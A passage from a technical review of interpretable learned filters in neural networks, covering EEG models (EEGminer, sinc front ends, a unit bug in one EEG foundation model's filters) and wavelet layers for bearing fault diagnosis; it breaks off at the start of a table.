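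The evidence for the sex and emotion features is weaker. Averaging the filters over ten runs was difficult, so the researchers showed the top five features from the best-scoring run and removed duplicates by hand. For sex, the magnitude features included more low beta activity at the back of the head in female participants. For emotion, they were mostly in the gamma band, with more gamma activity at the sides of the head during positive clips. The best run in the emotion task was the one whose one or two test participants were easiest to classify, so its features may not be typical of all ten runs.

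The researchers also checked the features against the data. They plotted the average difference between the two classes at each electrode and frequency, and all five magnitude features for sex were clearly visible. Most of the music features were too, but two were unclear. The model used theta at P7 and high beta at AF4, while the averages at those electrodes differed in alpha and low beta, respectively. They tested the correlation features with t-tests, and all differed in the expected direction, though some only weakly. These tests included the recordings the model was trained on, which makes the differences look more reliable than they are.

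### Weights that cancel noise

Even a correctly read weight may not show where the brain activity is. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, explain why with a simple example. One electrode records a signal of interest plus a heartbeat, and a second records only the heartbeat:

x₁ = s + d

x₂ = d

The best way to recover s is to subtract x₂ from x₁, which gives the electrodes weights of 1 and −1. The weights are equal in magnitude even though the second electrode contains none of the signal.

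In another of their examples, the best linear classifier gives electrode 2, which has no signal, twice the weight of electrode 1. The averages of the two classes differ only at electrode 1, but the electrodes share noise. The correlation with the correct class is 0.83 for electrode 1 alone, 0.04 for electrode 2 alone, and 0.92 for the classifier's output.

Haufe and colleagues point out that the problem affects any features computed from the recordings, which includes EEGminer's magnitudes and correlations. The music model, for example, counts gamma at the front of the head as evidence of music and gamma at T7 as evidence against it. Music may reduce gamma at T7. But if jaw tension adds gamma at all these electrodes, the model could be subtracting T7 to remove the muscle noise from the frontal measurements, and music might not affect T7. The sparsity penalty doesn't prevent this, because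 a feature that cancels noise reduces the error, so training can keep it despite the penalty.

The remedy is to calculate how strongly each feature varies together with the model's output. For a model with one output (here, the weighted sum before its conversion to a number between 0 and 1), the formula is

a = Σₓ·w / var(ŝ)

Here w is the list of weights, Σₓ is the covariance matrix of the features, and var(ŝ) is the variance of the output. Haufe and colleagues call the result a an activation pattern. In their second example, the noise has a variance of 1.02 at electrode 1 and 0.15 at electrode 2, with a covariance of −0.30. With weights of 1 and 2, the two entries before the division are

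electrode 1: 1 × 1.02 + 2 × (−0.30) = 0.42

electrode 2: 1 × (−0.30) + 2 × 0.15 = 0

The calculation correctly assigns the signal to electrode 1 alone. Including the difference between the classes in the covariance increases the first entry and leaves the second at zero.

Ludwig and colleagues treat the weights as measures of importance. Their plots of class averages partly substitute for the activation pattern, because they also show whether a feature differs between classes. Gamma at P7, which counts against music, differed between classes. Theta at P7 and high beta at AF4 did not clearly differ, so they may help cancel noise, or their filters may have settled slightly off the relevant band.

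The full calculation for EEGminer's magnitude version needs only a 28 × 28 covariance matrix. Researchers now use the method routinely. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* (2026) uses the version in MNE-Python, a toolbox for brain recordings, and *Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome* applies the same idea to connections between brain areas.

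The weights still describe the model exactly, and one needs them to predict how EEGminer will classify a new recording. The activation pattern is needed to learn which electrodes carry activity related to music. Neither can show whether the model has detected elapsed time instead of music, since elapsed time would produce real differences between the classes.

### Sinc layers with an ordinary back end

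Most other designed front ends for EEG put SincNet's filters before a conventional network. Borra, Fantozzi and Magosso (2020), in *Interpretable and Lightweight Convolutional Neural Network for EEG Decoding*, used this design to decode real and imagined movements. They report higher accuracy than other convolutional networks and learned features that match known motor activity.

Bria, Marrocco and Tortorella (2021), in *Sinc-based convolutional neural networks for EEG-BCI-based motor imagery classification*, put 32 sinc filters into a network based on EEGNet and trained it to classify whether a person was imagining moving the left hand, right hand, feet or tongue. When they trained and tested on the same person, accuracy was 70.6%, compared with 61.0% for EEGNet. When they tested on someone new, it was 59.0%, compared with 58.8%. They also gave their network four times as many filters as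 EEGNet and changed its normalisation and activation function, so even the larger gain can't be credited to the sinc filters alone.

Mayor-Torres, Ravanelli and colleagues (2021) made a more direct comparison in *Interpretable SincNet-based Deep Learning for Emotion Recognition from EEG brain activity*. Their network used the EEG of adolescents looking at photographs of faces to identify which emotion each face showed. Replacing the sinc layer with an ordinary convolution lowered accuracy from 90% to 85% for adolescents without autism and from 92% to 91% for those with autism. They tested on held-out trials from people already in the training data, so these figures don't show how well the network would work on new people.

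The filters in these models are too short to separate frequency bands as sharply as their cutoffs suggest. Bria and colleagues used 64 taps at 128 samples per second. By the design formula used earlier for SincNet, each edge of such a filter is about 6.6 Hz wide, which is wider than the entire 5 Hz alpha band. A filter with learned cutoffs of 8 and 13 Hz therefore also passes a good deal of theta and beta. In one EEG model, the filters even passed the wrong band altogether.

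### EEGminer on imagined movements

In *Unveiling multi-domain signatures of EEG oscillations using a fully-interpretable convolutional neural network*, Borra and Magosso (2025) tested EEGminer on tasks its designers had not chosen. They compared it with their own network, which has separate layers for bandpass filtering, combining electrodes and weighting moments in time. They trained a separate model for each person and tested it on a different recording session. The table gives accuracy in percent.

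| Model | Four movements, 22 electrodes | Left or right hand, 3 electrodes | Left or right hand, 62 electrodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borra and Magosso's network | 71.2 | 77.0 | 65.7 |
| ShallowConvNet | 58.2 | 74.3 | 64.3 |
| EEGNet | 57.8 | 72.0 | 61.3 |
| EEGminer, magnitude | 46.7 | 71.6 | 57.9 |
| Guessing | 25.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |

EEGminer did worst in all three columns, and on four movements it was 11 points behind EEGNet. Ludwig and colleagues had anticipated a weakness of this kind. EEGminer averages over the whole recording, while the brain's response to an imagined movement changes within seconds. The magnitude version also can't combine signals from several electrodes before measuring their strength. This limit may matter more than timing, because with only three electrodes to combine, EEGminer came within half a point of EEGNet.

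Borra and Magosso's network is more accurate than EEGminer but harder to read, because its final layer has about 6,500 weights, whereas a person can read all of EEGminer's weights in a few minutes. Borra and Magosso count 97.5% of their network's roughly 8,500 parameters as interpretable, compared with 37.4% for EEGminer's magnitude version, but the two percentages use different standards. EEGminer's figure matches a count of its filter parameters alone, while the figure for their own network includes the weights of its final layer. EEGminer's final-layer weights would also count by that standard.

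The same study compared three filter shapes within one network: sinc, bell curve and generalised Gaussian. Their accuracy on four movements was 71.4%, 70.4% and 71.2% respectively, and no difference was statistically significant in any task. The learned values of β tended towards the high, rectangular end of the range. However, Borra and Magosso converted every filter to 63 taps at 125 samples per second, which blurs each edge over about 6.5 Hz, so the three shapes produce similar filters for narrow bands. That could explain the similar accuracy, and it makes the high β values hard to interpret.

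### Sinc and free filters in one network

Wilson, Schirrmeister and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Riemannian Networks for End-to-End EEG Decoding*, replaced sinc filters with unconstrained ones and left the rest of the network unchanged. The network filters the EEG, calculates how the filtered signals vary together and classifies the resulting covariance matrix. They trained it on recordings of movement, using one to eight filters that were either shared among all electrodes or learned separately for each. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the eight filter counts.

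| Filters | Shared by all electrodes | Separate for each electrode |
|---|---|---|
| Sinc | 91.3 | 93.2 |
| Free | 88.3 | 94.6 |

The sinc constraint raised the score by three points when filters were shared but lowered it by 1.4 points when they were separate, and with separate filters the free ones were ahead at every size. Too little training data can't explain this pattern, because separate free filters have by far the most parameters to learn and did best. A lack of data may still explain SincNet's advantage in speech.

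Wilson and colleagues found that many of the free filters passed more than one band. At one electrode, a filter combined alpha and beta with high gamma, all of which change during movement. Such filters were most common when each electrode had its own. This suggests that the best combination of bands differs between electrodes, so a combined filter that helps at one electrode does harm when all electrodes share it. The researchers stress that this is only a correlation, and their count depends on peak-detection settings they chose by hand. Several sinc filters at one electrode could also cover the same bands separately, yet free filters performed better even with eight per electrode.

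The free filters could still be interpreted as a group, because their average response had peaks at 8 to 20 Hz, 20 to 35 Hz and 65 to 90 Hz, which fit what neuroscientists know about movement. EEGminer could not have found the highest peak in the museum recordings, because its designers had removed everything above 45 Hz. *EEGMiner*, a version in the public software library Braindecode, also keeps the filter centres between 1 and 45 Hz by default, so someone studying movement would have to raise the upper limit before training.

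## An EEG front end that passed the wrong frequencies

A filter's cutoffs describe what it passes only if the code that turns them into taps is correct. In October 2026, a team comparing EEG models reported that the code for its own model was wrong. The filters were designed for bands between 2 and 100 Hz but mostly passed frequencies below 1 Hz. The model still outscored five published models on several tasks.

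In *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026), Jeon, Cho and Suh tested six foundation models, which are networks trained on large collections of unlabelled recordings and then adapted to many tasks. Five were public and the sixth was their own, EEG-OmniJEPA, which learns by predicting its own internal description of one part of a recording from other parts. The training data came from the collection used to train *REVE* (2025), another EEG model. That collection has over 60,000 hours of recordings from 25,000 people.

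The front end applies 64 sinc filters with learnable cutoffs to EEG recorded at 200 samples per second. The designed bands are only a few hertz wide, such as 2–5 Hz for the lowest filter, 10–13 Hz for the sixth and 97–100 Hz for the highest. Jeon and colleagues establish the fault by comparing their formula with SincNet's and measuring which frequencies the filters pass.

### Seconds instead of samples

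The formula in *Speaker Recognition from Raw Waveform with SincNet* multiplies each cutoff by the tap's position, and the product has to be a number of cycles. Cycles per sample times samples gives cycles, and so does cycles per second times seconds. Jeon and colleagues multiplied cycles per sample by seconds. With fs for the sampling rate, their taps were in effect

g[n] = 2·f2·sinc(2π·f2·n/fs) − 2·f1·sinc(2π·f1·n/fs)

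This formula uses n/fs where SincNet uses n. With fs at 200, the change has the same effect on the band as dividing both cutoffs by 200. The nominal band of the 10–13 Hz filter therefore becomes 0.05–0.065 Hz, and the full 2–100 Hz range becomes 0.01–0.5 Hz.

A filter would have to be minutes long to isolate a band as narrow as 0.05 to 0.065 Hz, but the gains that Jeon and colleagues published match filters of 501 taps, or 2.5 seconds. The wave in a correct 10–13 Hz filter completes about 29 cycles in that time. In the faulty filter, one cycle takes 17 seconds, so the taps cover only the top of a single crest, and before windowing the outermost ones are still 90% as large as the middle one. The Hamming window then tapers the taps, which makes the filter a weighted average over 2.5 seconds, a form of low-pass filter.

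The same thing happens to most of the other filters, so they become nearly identical. Only the filters for the highest bands look different, because their waves are fast enough to complete about one cycle within the filter. Jeon and colleagues report that the edges of the faulty filters, where the power falls to half, lie between 0.24 and 0.73 Hz.

The table shows gains for pure tones, meaning the strength of the output divided by the strength of the input.

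| Designed band | Version | 0.3 Hz | 2 Hz | 10 Hz | 40 Hz |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2–5 Hz | faulty | 169.71 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 10–13 Hz | faulty | 169.18 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| 38–42 Hz | faulty | 161.70 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| 10–13 Hz | corrected | 0.01 | 0.02 | 27.63 | 0.00 |
| 38–42 Hz | corrected | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 28.42 |

Later layers can rescale a filter's output, so only its relative gains across frequencies matter. The faulty 10–13 Hz filter passes a 0.3 Hz tone more than 2,000 times as strongly as a 10 Hz tone. With the correct index, the same filter passes the 10 Hz tone and almost completely blocks the 0.3 Hz one.

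Training was very unlikely to repair the filters. A faulty filter would need a nominal cutoff of about 2,000 Hz, ten times the sampling rate, to pass 10 Hz, and training moves the cutoffs only in small steps.

The mistake is easy to make because correct programs handle the units differently from one another. *Source code for speechbrain.nnet.CNN* (Ravanelli, Zhong and colleagues) keeps the cutoffs in hertz and converts the tap positions to seconds. *Implementation of SincConv layer in pytorch* (Bredin, 2018) divides both the cutoffs and the positions by the sampling rate, then multiplies by the sampling rate once inside the sinc. Deleting that multiplication would produce exactly this error, although there is no evidence that the EEG model's code came from Bredin's.

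### What was left of the signal

Jeon and colleagues also measured how power was distributed across frequencies before and after the front end, using real recordings from part of Lee2019, a dataset recorded while people imagined movements. The table gives the percentage of power in each frequency range.

| Signal | 0–1 Hz | 1–4 Hz | 4–8 Hz | 8–13 Hz | 13–30 Hz | 30–75 Hz |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
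| Before the front end | 37.4 | 29.0 | 6.3 | 7.5 | 6.9 | 12.7 |
| After the faulty filters | 91.2 | 7.2 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| After the corrected filters | 0.2 | 9.4 | 16.0 | 20.4 | 18.6 | 34.9 |

The alpha and beta bands, from 8 to 30 Hz, fell from 14.4% to 0.6% of the power. Researchers usually look for these rhythms when someone imagines a movement.

The large share of EEG power below 1 Hz helps explain why the model kept working. With the same error, SincNet's 251-tap filters would have passed mainly sound below about 40 Hz, where speech has very little energy, and the failure would probably have been obvious.

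### Better scores with the wrong filters

During development, the faulty front end looked like an improvement. Jeon and colleagues judged versions of the model partly by training a linear probe on one of its layers. The probe scored 0.538 when the first stage was an ordinary convolution and 0.715 when it used sinc filters, slightly above the 0.691 for a probe on conventional band power.

For the final evaluation, they froze each model, trained a probe on every layer and used validation data to choose the best layer. They did the same with a randomly initialised copy of each model. As a baseline, they gave the probe only the log power in five frequency bands at each electrode. The scores for Lee2019 and P300 are the chance that the probe ranks an example of one class above an example of the other. The P300 is a brain response about 0.3 seconds after an event that someone is waiting for. The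 other rows use accuracy or F1. The band-power scores are ranges because each model prepares the recordings slightly differently.

| Task | In-house model | In-house, random | Best public model | Band power | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined movement, Lee2019 | 0.709 | 0.702 | 0.570 | 0.733–0.743 | 0.50 |
| Imagined movement, four classes | 0.370 | 0.365 | 0.354 | 0.514–0.516 | 0.25 |
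| P300 | 0.795 | 0.763 | 0.768 | 0.589–0.594 | 0.50 |
| Sleep stage | 0.366 | 0.360 | 0.596 | 0.511–0.520 | 0.20 |
| Emotion, eight classes | 0.147 | 0.142 | 0.168 | 0.177–0.190 | 0.125 |

The in-house model beat all five public models on imagined movement and P300, but came last on sleep, emotion and Alzheimer's detection. Jeon and colleagues attribute this split to the filters. Slow voltage changes that follow an event can pass through them, but the usual signs of sleep stages, emotion and Alzheimer's disease are differences in band power, mostly at frequencies the filters block.

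Slow EEG can carry information about movement. *Upper limb movements can be decoded from the time-domain of low-frequency EEG* describes experiments that used only signals below 3 Hz, recorded from 15 people as they performed or imagined six arm and hand movements. But the faulty filters would also pass signals from small eye movements towards a cue on the screen, and the scores can't show whether the model used those or the slow EEG.

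Few of these scores were evidence of a broken front end. Pretraining added at most 0.032 to the in-house model's scores in the table, but it did little for several public models too. On sleep and on emotion, three of the six models did at least as well with random weights. Band power beat all the public models on four-class movement, so its easy win over the in-house model there was weak evidence of a fault, even though that model had dozens of filters in the relevant range.

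The sleep result was the best clue. All five public models beat band power on that task, while the in-house model scored far below it. But a low score on one task can have many causes, such as unsuitable training data or a poor back end. Jeon and colleagues had developed the model using Lee2019, where it did well, and added the sleep task only after seeing their first results.

The high score on Lee2019 also came from an earlier layer. At the model's output, the probe scored 0.506, about the same as guessing. The randomly initialised copy dropped similarly between its best layer and its output, so Jeon and colleagues credit the front end's design, rather than pretraining, for the earlier layer's score. When they fine-tuned whole models instead of freezing them, the in-house model scored 0.515 on Lee2019, while CBraMod, a public model, scored 0.848.

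They also conclude that the public models' frozen layers probably make little alpha or beta power available to a linear probe, since a model that receives almost none of that power outranked these models on imagined movement. EEGNet reached 0.552 on the four-class task after training from scratch, which shows that the information was in the recordings.

Jeon and colleagues did not retrain their model with corrected filters, so it isn't known whether that would improve its performance. The model might do better on sleep and emotion but worse on P300, since the corrected filters remove almost everything below 1 Hz.

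### The pure-tone test

One can catch such an error by feeding the front end sine waves of known frequency and strength, one at a time, and measuring the strength of each filter's output. A filter with a nominal band of 10–13 Hz should respond much more strongly to tones in that range than to tones well outside it. The response will fall off gradually at the band's edges because the filter has a finite length, but it should be strongest inside the band. The faulty 10–13 Hz filter fails this test because it has the same gain, 0.07, at 10 Hz, 20 Hz and 40 Hz.

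The test tones must cover the right frequencies. Jeon and colleagues used seven, from 0.3 to 70 Hz. Without the 0.3 Hz tone, they would have seen that the filters passed almost nothing in their nominal bands, but not what they passed instead. None of the tones fell between 97 and 100 Hz, so the corrected filter for that band had a gain of 0.00 at all seven. That result shows that the filter blocks other frequencies, but not that it passes its own. Each tone should also last longer than the filter, and the measurement should exclude the ends of the output, where the filter extends past the recording.

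For a linear filter, computing the frequency response directly from the taps gives the same information as testing with pure tones and would have exposed this error. But pure tones can test more of the system. If a developer saves a tone as an ordinary recording and loads it with the model's usual software, the test also catches a wrong sampling rate or a resampling mistake. Pure tones also work on front ends with nonlinear steps, although the response can then depend on the tone's strength.

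EEG researchers already test hardware this way. *The two decades brainclinics research archive for insights in neurophysiology (TDBRAIN) database* describes how a team fed sine waves at 22 frequencies, from 0.5 to 99 Hz, into two of its amplifiers. The response was flat up to around 80 Hz and then declined, which the team traced to a low-pass filter set at 100 Hz.

The signal-processing software NeuroDSP automatically warns users when a filter fails to weaken unwanted frequencies to a tenth of their original strength. In the example in its *Filter Checks*, a filter that should remove 60 Hz interference from power lines is too short to do so. A neural network's filters can change during training, so a developer would need to run a similar check after training as well as before.

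### Why the nominal bands mattered

The fault was recognisable because each sinc filter had a stated band that could be compared with its measured response. The filters in an ordinary convolutional layer have no stated bands. If they passed only frequencies below 1 Hz, a plot of their responses would show that, but nobody could tell from the plot alone that something had gone wrong, because the filters might have learned to pass those frequencies as the most useful ones.

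The stated bands can also mislead anyone who doesn't measure the filters. Ravanelli and Bengio write that SincNet's filters depend only on "parameters with a clear physical meaning", which is true when the formula is right. A neuroscientist could have taken EEG-OmniJEPA's 10–13 Hz filter for an alpha detector and found a plausible reason for it to help with imagined movement. The faulty version's cutoffs would have looked as reasonable as those of a correct version.

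Models without readable filters can favour low frequencies even when they have no known bug. In *Aperiodic and Low-Frequency Spectral Bias in Reconstruction based EEG Foundation Models*, Kommineni, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave three public models artificial EEG with one rhythm at a known frequency between 1 and 60 Hz. A linear probe on the models' outputs could not reliably recover that frequency. It could recover the strength of a 10 Hz rhythm, but did worse as the frequency rose towards 50 Hz. Kommineni and colleagues attribute this to the training objective, because the models learn to fill in missing parts of a recording, and most of the power they have to reproduce is slow background activity.

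In *Probing Spatial and Spectral Grounding in EEG Foundation Models*, Avramidis, Tashev and Emmanouilidou (2026) adapted the idea to real recordings. They added a weak rhythm in the delta, theta, alpha or beta band and trained a classifier to identify the band from the change in a model's activations. The classifier could detect weaker rhythms with REVE and LaBraM, another public model, than with the other three models they tested.

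This method works on any model, but it only shows whether a trained classifier can find traces of a rhythm inside the model, while the pure-tone test shows which frequencies a particular filter passes. It also doesn't show that the model's decisions depend on the rhythm in a sensible way. When Avramidis and colleagues added a seizure-like rhythm to recordings without seizures, a seizure detector built on LaBraM raised its estimated probability of a seizure by 0.131, but adding random noise of the same power raised it by 0.115.

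## Wavelet layers for diagnosing machine faults

A pure-tone test can confirm that a filter passes its stated band, but it can't show whether that band is relevant to the task. For rotating machines, engineers can partly predict which bands are relevant, because a bearing's geometry and speed determine how often a defect causes an impact. This gives them an independent standard for judging a trained filter.

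### Impacts and the ringing they cause

A rolling bearing usually has an inner ring that turns with the shaft, an outer ring that stays still, and balls or rollers between them. If the outer ring is cracked, each ball strikes the crack as it rolls over it. *Does Your Model Think Like an Engineer?* (Decker, Lebacher and Tresp, 2023) treats the bearing and the parts attached to it as a simple mechanical system that rings like a bell after each impact.

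The number of impacts per second is

f = (n/2)·fr·(1 − (d/D)·cos α)

Here n is the number of balls, fr the number of shaft turns per second, d the diameter of a ball, D the diameter of the circle through the balls' centres, and α the angle at which the balls press on the rings. The balls roll between a moving ring and a fixed one, so they circle the shaft at a little under half its speed.

*A Multi-level Information Integration Framework for Physically Verifiable Fault Diagnosis* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the impact rates for cracked bearings in a dataset from Paderborn University. Each second, the shaft turns 25 times and the eight balls circle it about 9.5 times, so a crack in the outer ring causes 76.3 impacts per second. A crack in the inner ring, which turns with the shaft, causes 123.7. Decker and colleagues allow for a deviation of up to 2% in real machines.

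The ringing usually has a much higher frequency, often thousands of hertz, which depends on the stiffness and mass of the parts. If the housing rings at 4,000 Hz, the sensor records a short burst at that frequency every 13.1 milliseconds. A filter that passes 3,500 to 4,500 Hz picks out these bursts, and the strength of its output rises and falls 76.3 times a second. Engineers detect this rhythm with envelope analysis. They trace the strength of the vibration over time, compute the spectrum of that trace and look for peaks at the fault frequency and its multiples.

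A useful first-layer filter would therefore normally match a resonance, which engineers know only roughly until they measure it. The fault frequency, which they can calculate, appears as the rate at which bursts repeat in the filter's output. To check a trained filter against the fault frequency, engineers need the envelope spectrum of that output as well as the filter's frequency response.

### Wavelets in place of free taps

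A wavelet is a short wave that can be stretched and moved. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *WaveletKernelNet*, used wavelets as the first-layer filters of a small convolutional network. Each filter has two learned numbers, a scale s and a shift u:

ψ(u,s)(t) = (1/√s)·ψ((t − u)/s)

The function ψ on the right is the mother wavelet, a fixed shape that the designer chooses. Li and colleagues tried three:

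- The Morlet wavelet is a cosine under a bell curve, cos(5t)·e^(−t²/2).
- The Mexican hat is a single hump with a dip on each side.
- The Laplace wavelet starts abruptly and then dies away, like the ringing after an impact.

The Morlet wavelet has the same form as LEAF's Gabor filters, but a single number, the scale s, sets both its centre frequency and its bandwidth. With time measured in samples, the centre frequency is 0.80/s cycles per sample and the bandwidth at half strength is 0.37/s, so the centre frequency is always about 2.1 times the bandwidth.

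The shift doesn't indicate frequency. Convolution moves the filter along the signal, so shifting the wavelet inside the filter only delays or advances the output, unless the filter's edge cuts off part of the wavelet. The layer has 100 filters and learns a scale and a shift for each, but only the scales can be read as frequencies. These 200 parameters compare with 1,700 in an unconstrained layer of the same size and about 45,000 in the back end.

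The filters are also very short. Each has 16 taps, which cover 0.17 milliseconds at the main dataset's rate of 96,000 samples per second, or one cycle at 6,000 Hz. A Morlet wavelet centred much below that frequency doesn't fit in the filter, so the filter passes a much wider band than the wavelet's scale implies.

### Accuracy with three wavelets

Li and colleagues recorded tapered roller bearings in seven conditions, one healthy and six with different kinds of damage, all at 1,200 turns per minute (rpm). They also tested the network on helical gears and on bevel gears from an aircraft engine. The table gives accuracy in percent. Each bearing figure is an average over 20 runs.

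| First layer | Bearings | Helical gears | Bevel gears, 500 rpm | Bevel gears, 2,000 rpm | Bevel gears, 3,900 rpm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace | 99.9 | 97.6 | 98.9 | 98.7 | 99.4 |
| Morlet | 92.9 | 95.2 | 87.5 | 98.0 | 94.9 |
| Mexican hat | 92.6 | 94.7 | 87.9 | 95.2 | 96.3 |
| Sine wave | 86.7 | 77.2 | 86.4 | 88.9 | 81.5 |
| Free filters | 89.6 | 83.5 | 80.6 | 94.6 | 92.0 |

The Laplace wavelet did best in every case, which is consistent with the physics, since its shape resembles the ringing an impact causes. Li and colleagues make the same argument and add that a sine wave suits steady vibration better than impacts.

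Some of the gap may come from failed training runs. For free filters on the helical gears, the variance between runs is 0.081, while for all three wavelets it rounds to zero. If these variances were calculated from accuracies written as fractions, the free filters had a standard deviation of about 28 percentage points. The mean and variance would be nearly the same if three runs out of 20 did no better than guessing and the rest reached about 96%. In that case, the wavelets would have made training more reliable but improved a successful run by only about two points.

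Li and colleagues did not test the network with added noise. They report that the training error fell fastest with the Laplace wavelet and attribute this to the smaller number of parameters.

### Evidence from plots

*WaveletKernelNet* supports its claim of interpretability with plots. One shows the first layer's output for a single vibration sample, where the Laplace filters mark the impact most clearly. Others show the filters' shapes before and after training. Some papers offer less evidence than this. Cummins and colleagues excluded 34 articles from their review for mentioning an explanation method without showing any of its output.

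Li and colleagues don't convert the learned scales to hertz or compare them with a measured resonance, and they don't look for a fault frequency in the filters' output. They couldn't have found one, because each sample they gave the network has 1,000 points and lasts about 10 milliseconds, in which the shaft makes only a fifth of a turn.

### A transform as a convolutional layer

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *TFN*, built a layer that works like a spectrogram with adjustable frequencies. TFN stands for Time-Frequency Network. The basic TFN filter has these taps:

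ψ[n] = e^(−½·(n/(0.52·N))²) · e^(i2πfn)

As in LEAF, each filter pairs a cosine with a sine under the same bell curve, and the layer combines their outputs to measure the strength of the vibration near frequency f. For a signal with the ringing described above, this strength is the envelope an engineer would examine.

A basic filter has one learned number, its frequency f, which training can set between 0 and 0.5 cycles per sample. Chen, Wang and colleagues also tried chirplet and Morlet variants. The chirplet has a second learned number that makes the frequency rise or fall steadily within the filter, which widens its band. The Morlet version learns a scale instead of a frequency.

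The basic and chirplet filters each have 2N − 1 taps, where N is the number of filters in the layer, so a layer of 16 uses 31-tap filters and a layer of 128 uses 255-tap filters. Accuracy generally rose with the number of filters. Chen, Wang and colleagues attribute this to the extra time-frequency information, but it could also be because longer filters separate frequencies better.

### TFN's accuracy, noise tests and speed

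The first test used bearing recordings from Case Western Reserve University (CWRU), covering nine combinations of fault type and size, plus a healthy state. Accuracy was close to 100% with 64 or 128 filters. Chen, Wang and colleagues also put a 128-filter version of the layer in front of three standard networks. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Back end | No added layer | Basic TFN | Chirplet | Morlet |
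|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 90.0 | 95.7 | 94.3 | 99.0 |
| AlexNet | 97.3 | 98.3 | 97.8 | 99.9 |
| ResNet | 97.7 | 99.6 | 98.8 | 99.96 |

These comparisons count any benefit of adding a layer as a benefit of the transform. A test on bearings from a spacecraft-type flywheel separates the two effects. The back end alone reached 87.3%, and adding a layer of free filters raised this to about 93%. With SincNet's filters the result was 96.7%, and with the basic TFN filters it was 98.3%. The WaveletKernelNet layers did about as well as the free layer or slightly better, so the test did not reproduce their large advantage in the original study.

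The researchers added random noise as strong as the signal to the flywheel and planetary gearbox recordings. The gearbox task remained easy, since the back end alone scored 97.8%. They used one noise level and added it before training, so the tests show that TFN can learn from noisy recordings, but not whether it can handle noise that was absent from training.

With five training samples per class from CWRU, TFN reached about 75%, while the other models stayed below 65%. With 50 per class, TFN was close to 100%.

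It also needed the fewest passes through the data, but each pass was slow. With 128 filters, training took about 400 seconds with TFN and 350 with SincNet or WaveletKernelNet, compared with 22 seconds for the back end alone. Having fewer parameters in the first layer therefore didn't make training faster.

### Reading TFN's frequencies

To interpret a trained TFN, Chen, Wang and colleagues averaged the frequency responses of all its filters and compared the result with the average spectrum of the recordings. They marked the bands where the spectrum was strongest, four for CWRU and five for each of the other datasets, and called them information bands. The basic filters had peaks in all of these bands and one or two peaks outside them. The chirplets had almost no peaks outside the bands, so the researchers judged them the most interpretable.

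This goes further than a plot of filter shapes, because it compares the filters with something outside the network. But it compares them with the loudest frequencies, which a healthy machine also has. SincNet's filters moved away from a loud band of noise because the noise didn't help with the task. Without a comparison between healthy and damaged bearings, a match with the overall spectrum doesn't show that a band carries information about faults.

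The chirplets' lack of stray peaks is also weaker evidence than it looks. According to the researchers, a chirplet that picks up nothing useful can widen its band. This spreads its response over more frequencies and lowers the peak, but the sum of the squared taps stays the same. The filter still passes the stray frequencies, but they are harder to see in the plot.

The Morlet version was the most accurate in the table above, but its average response hardly changed during training. Frequencies that appear as new peaks in the plot therefore can't explain much of its accuracy.

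The researchers also interpreted a different model from the ones they tested for accuracy. To make the plot clearer, they used eight filters on recordings at 12,000 samples per second, while the CWRU accuracies came from models with 16 to 128 filters on recordings at 48,000 samples per second. By the formula, each of the eight basic filters is at least 1,000 Hz wide, so these filters could locate a resonance only roughly.

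None of this tests the filters against known fault frequencies. Such a test would be fairly easy, because a convolutional filter trained on 1,024-point samples can also run over a whole recording. An engineer could apply each trained filter to several seconds of vibration, compute the envelope spectrum of the output and look for the calculated fault frequency. The engineer could then disable the filters whose spectra show that frequency to test whether the diagnosis depends on them.

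Even if the filters passed this test, the back end might not use the rhythm of the impacts. Judging by TFN's layer sizes with 64 filters, each feature before the final pooling depends on about 150 samples, or 3 milliseconds at 48,000 samples per second, while impacts at a fault frequency of 100 Hz are 10 milliseconds apart.

### Checks against known fault frequencies

Decker and colleagues tested whether ordinary networks, with no designed front end, use the outer-ring fault frequency. They rewrote each network's input in terms of its envelope spectrum, then measured how much the network's decision depended on the fault frequency and its multiples. Of three networks trained on damage made in a workshop, the convolutional one relied on these frequencies most and was also best at detecting real damage. With only three networks, the match between reliance and detection could be chance, but the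 method measures how much a network uses the fault frequencies as well as whether it covers them.

*FE-MCFormer* (2025) compares the frequencies that a network keeps from very noisy compressor recordings with the machine's rotation frequency. The cleaned signal contains that frequency, 32 Hz, and its multiples at 64, 96 and 128 Hz. According to the paper, the 32 Hz component may come from the rotor's normal response, so a match with a known frequency doesn't always indicate a fault.

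Chen, Liu and colleagues trained a network to output a fault frequency along with its diagnosis, so an engineer can compare that frequency with the one calculated for the diagnosed fault. On the Paderborn data, the two frequencies were within 5 Hz of each other for 79% of the fault diagnoses, and 0.03% of those diagnoses were wrong. When the two differed by more than 20 Hz, 15% of the diagnoses were wrong.

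The number is useful as a warning, but it isn't a measurement of the rhythm. The researchers trained the network to output the calculated value, and each 16-millisecond sample lasts only about 1.2 times the gap between outer-ring impacts. They suggest the network infers the frequency from other signal features related to the fault and the speed. The check also can't catch a damaged bearing that the network classifies as healthy. The classifier's confidence was slightly better at identifying errors (0.983 against 0.970, where 1 is perfect).

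### One bearing for each fault

The near-perfect accuracies on laboratory data may largely reflect how researchers divide the recordings. Li and colleagues cut long recordings into short samples and split these at random between training and testing. Chen, Wang and colleagues also took training and test samples from the same recordings. As with the bathroom sounds, a network can succeed by recognising the source of a recording. In CWRU, each combination of fault type and size comes from a different bearing, so accuracy on a task with one class per combination doesn't show whether the network recognises the fault or the bearing. *WaveletKernelNet* likewise describes two minutes of recording for each kind of bearing damage. The healthy state has the same problem because CWRU has only one healthy configuration, as *Benchmarking deep learning models for bearing fault diagnosis using the CWRU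 dataset* (2024) points out.

Vieira, Bauler and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models*, measured how much this matters. They trained a standard convolutional network and changed only the test recordings, so differences in training could not affect the result. The table gives the percentage chance that the network ranks a recording with a given fault above one without it, where guessing would score 50.

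| Test recordings | CWRU | Paderborn | Ottawa |
|---|---|---|---|
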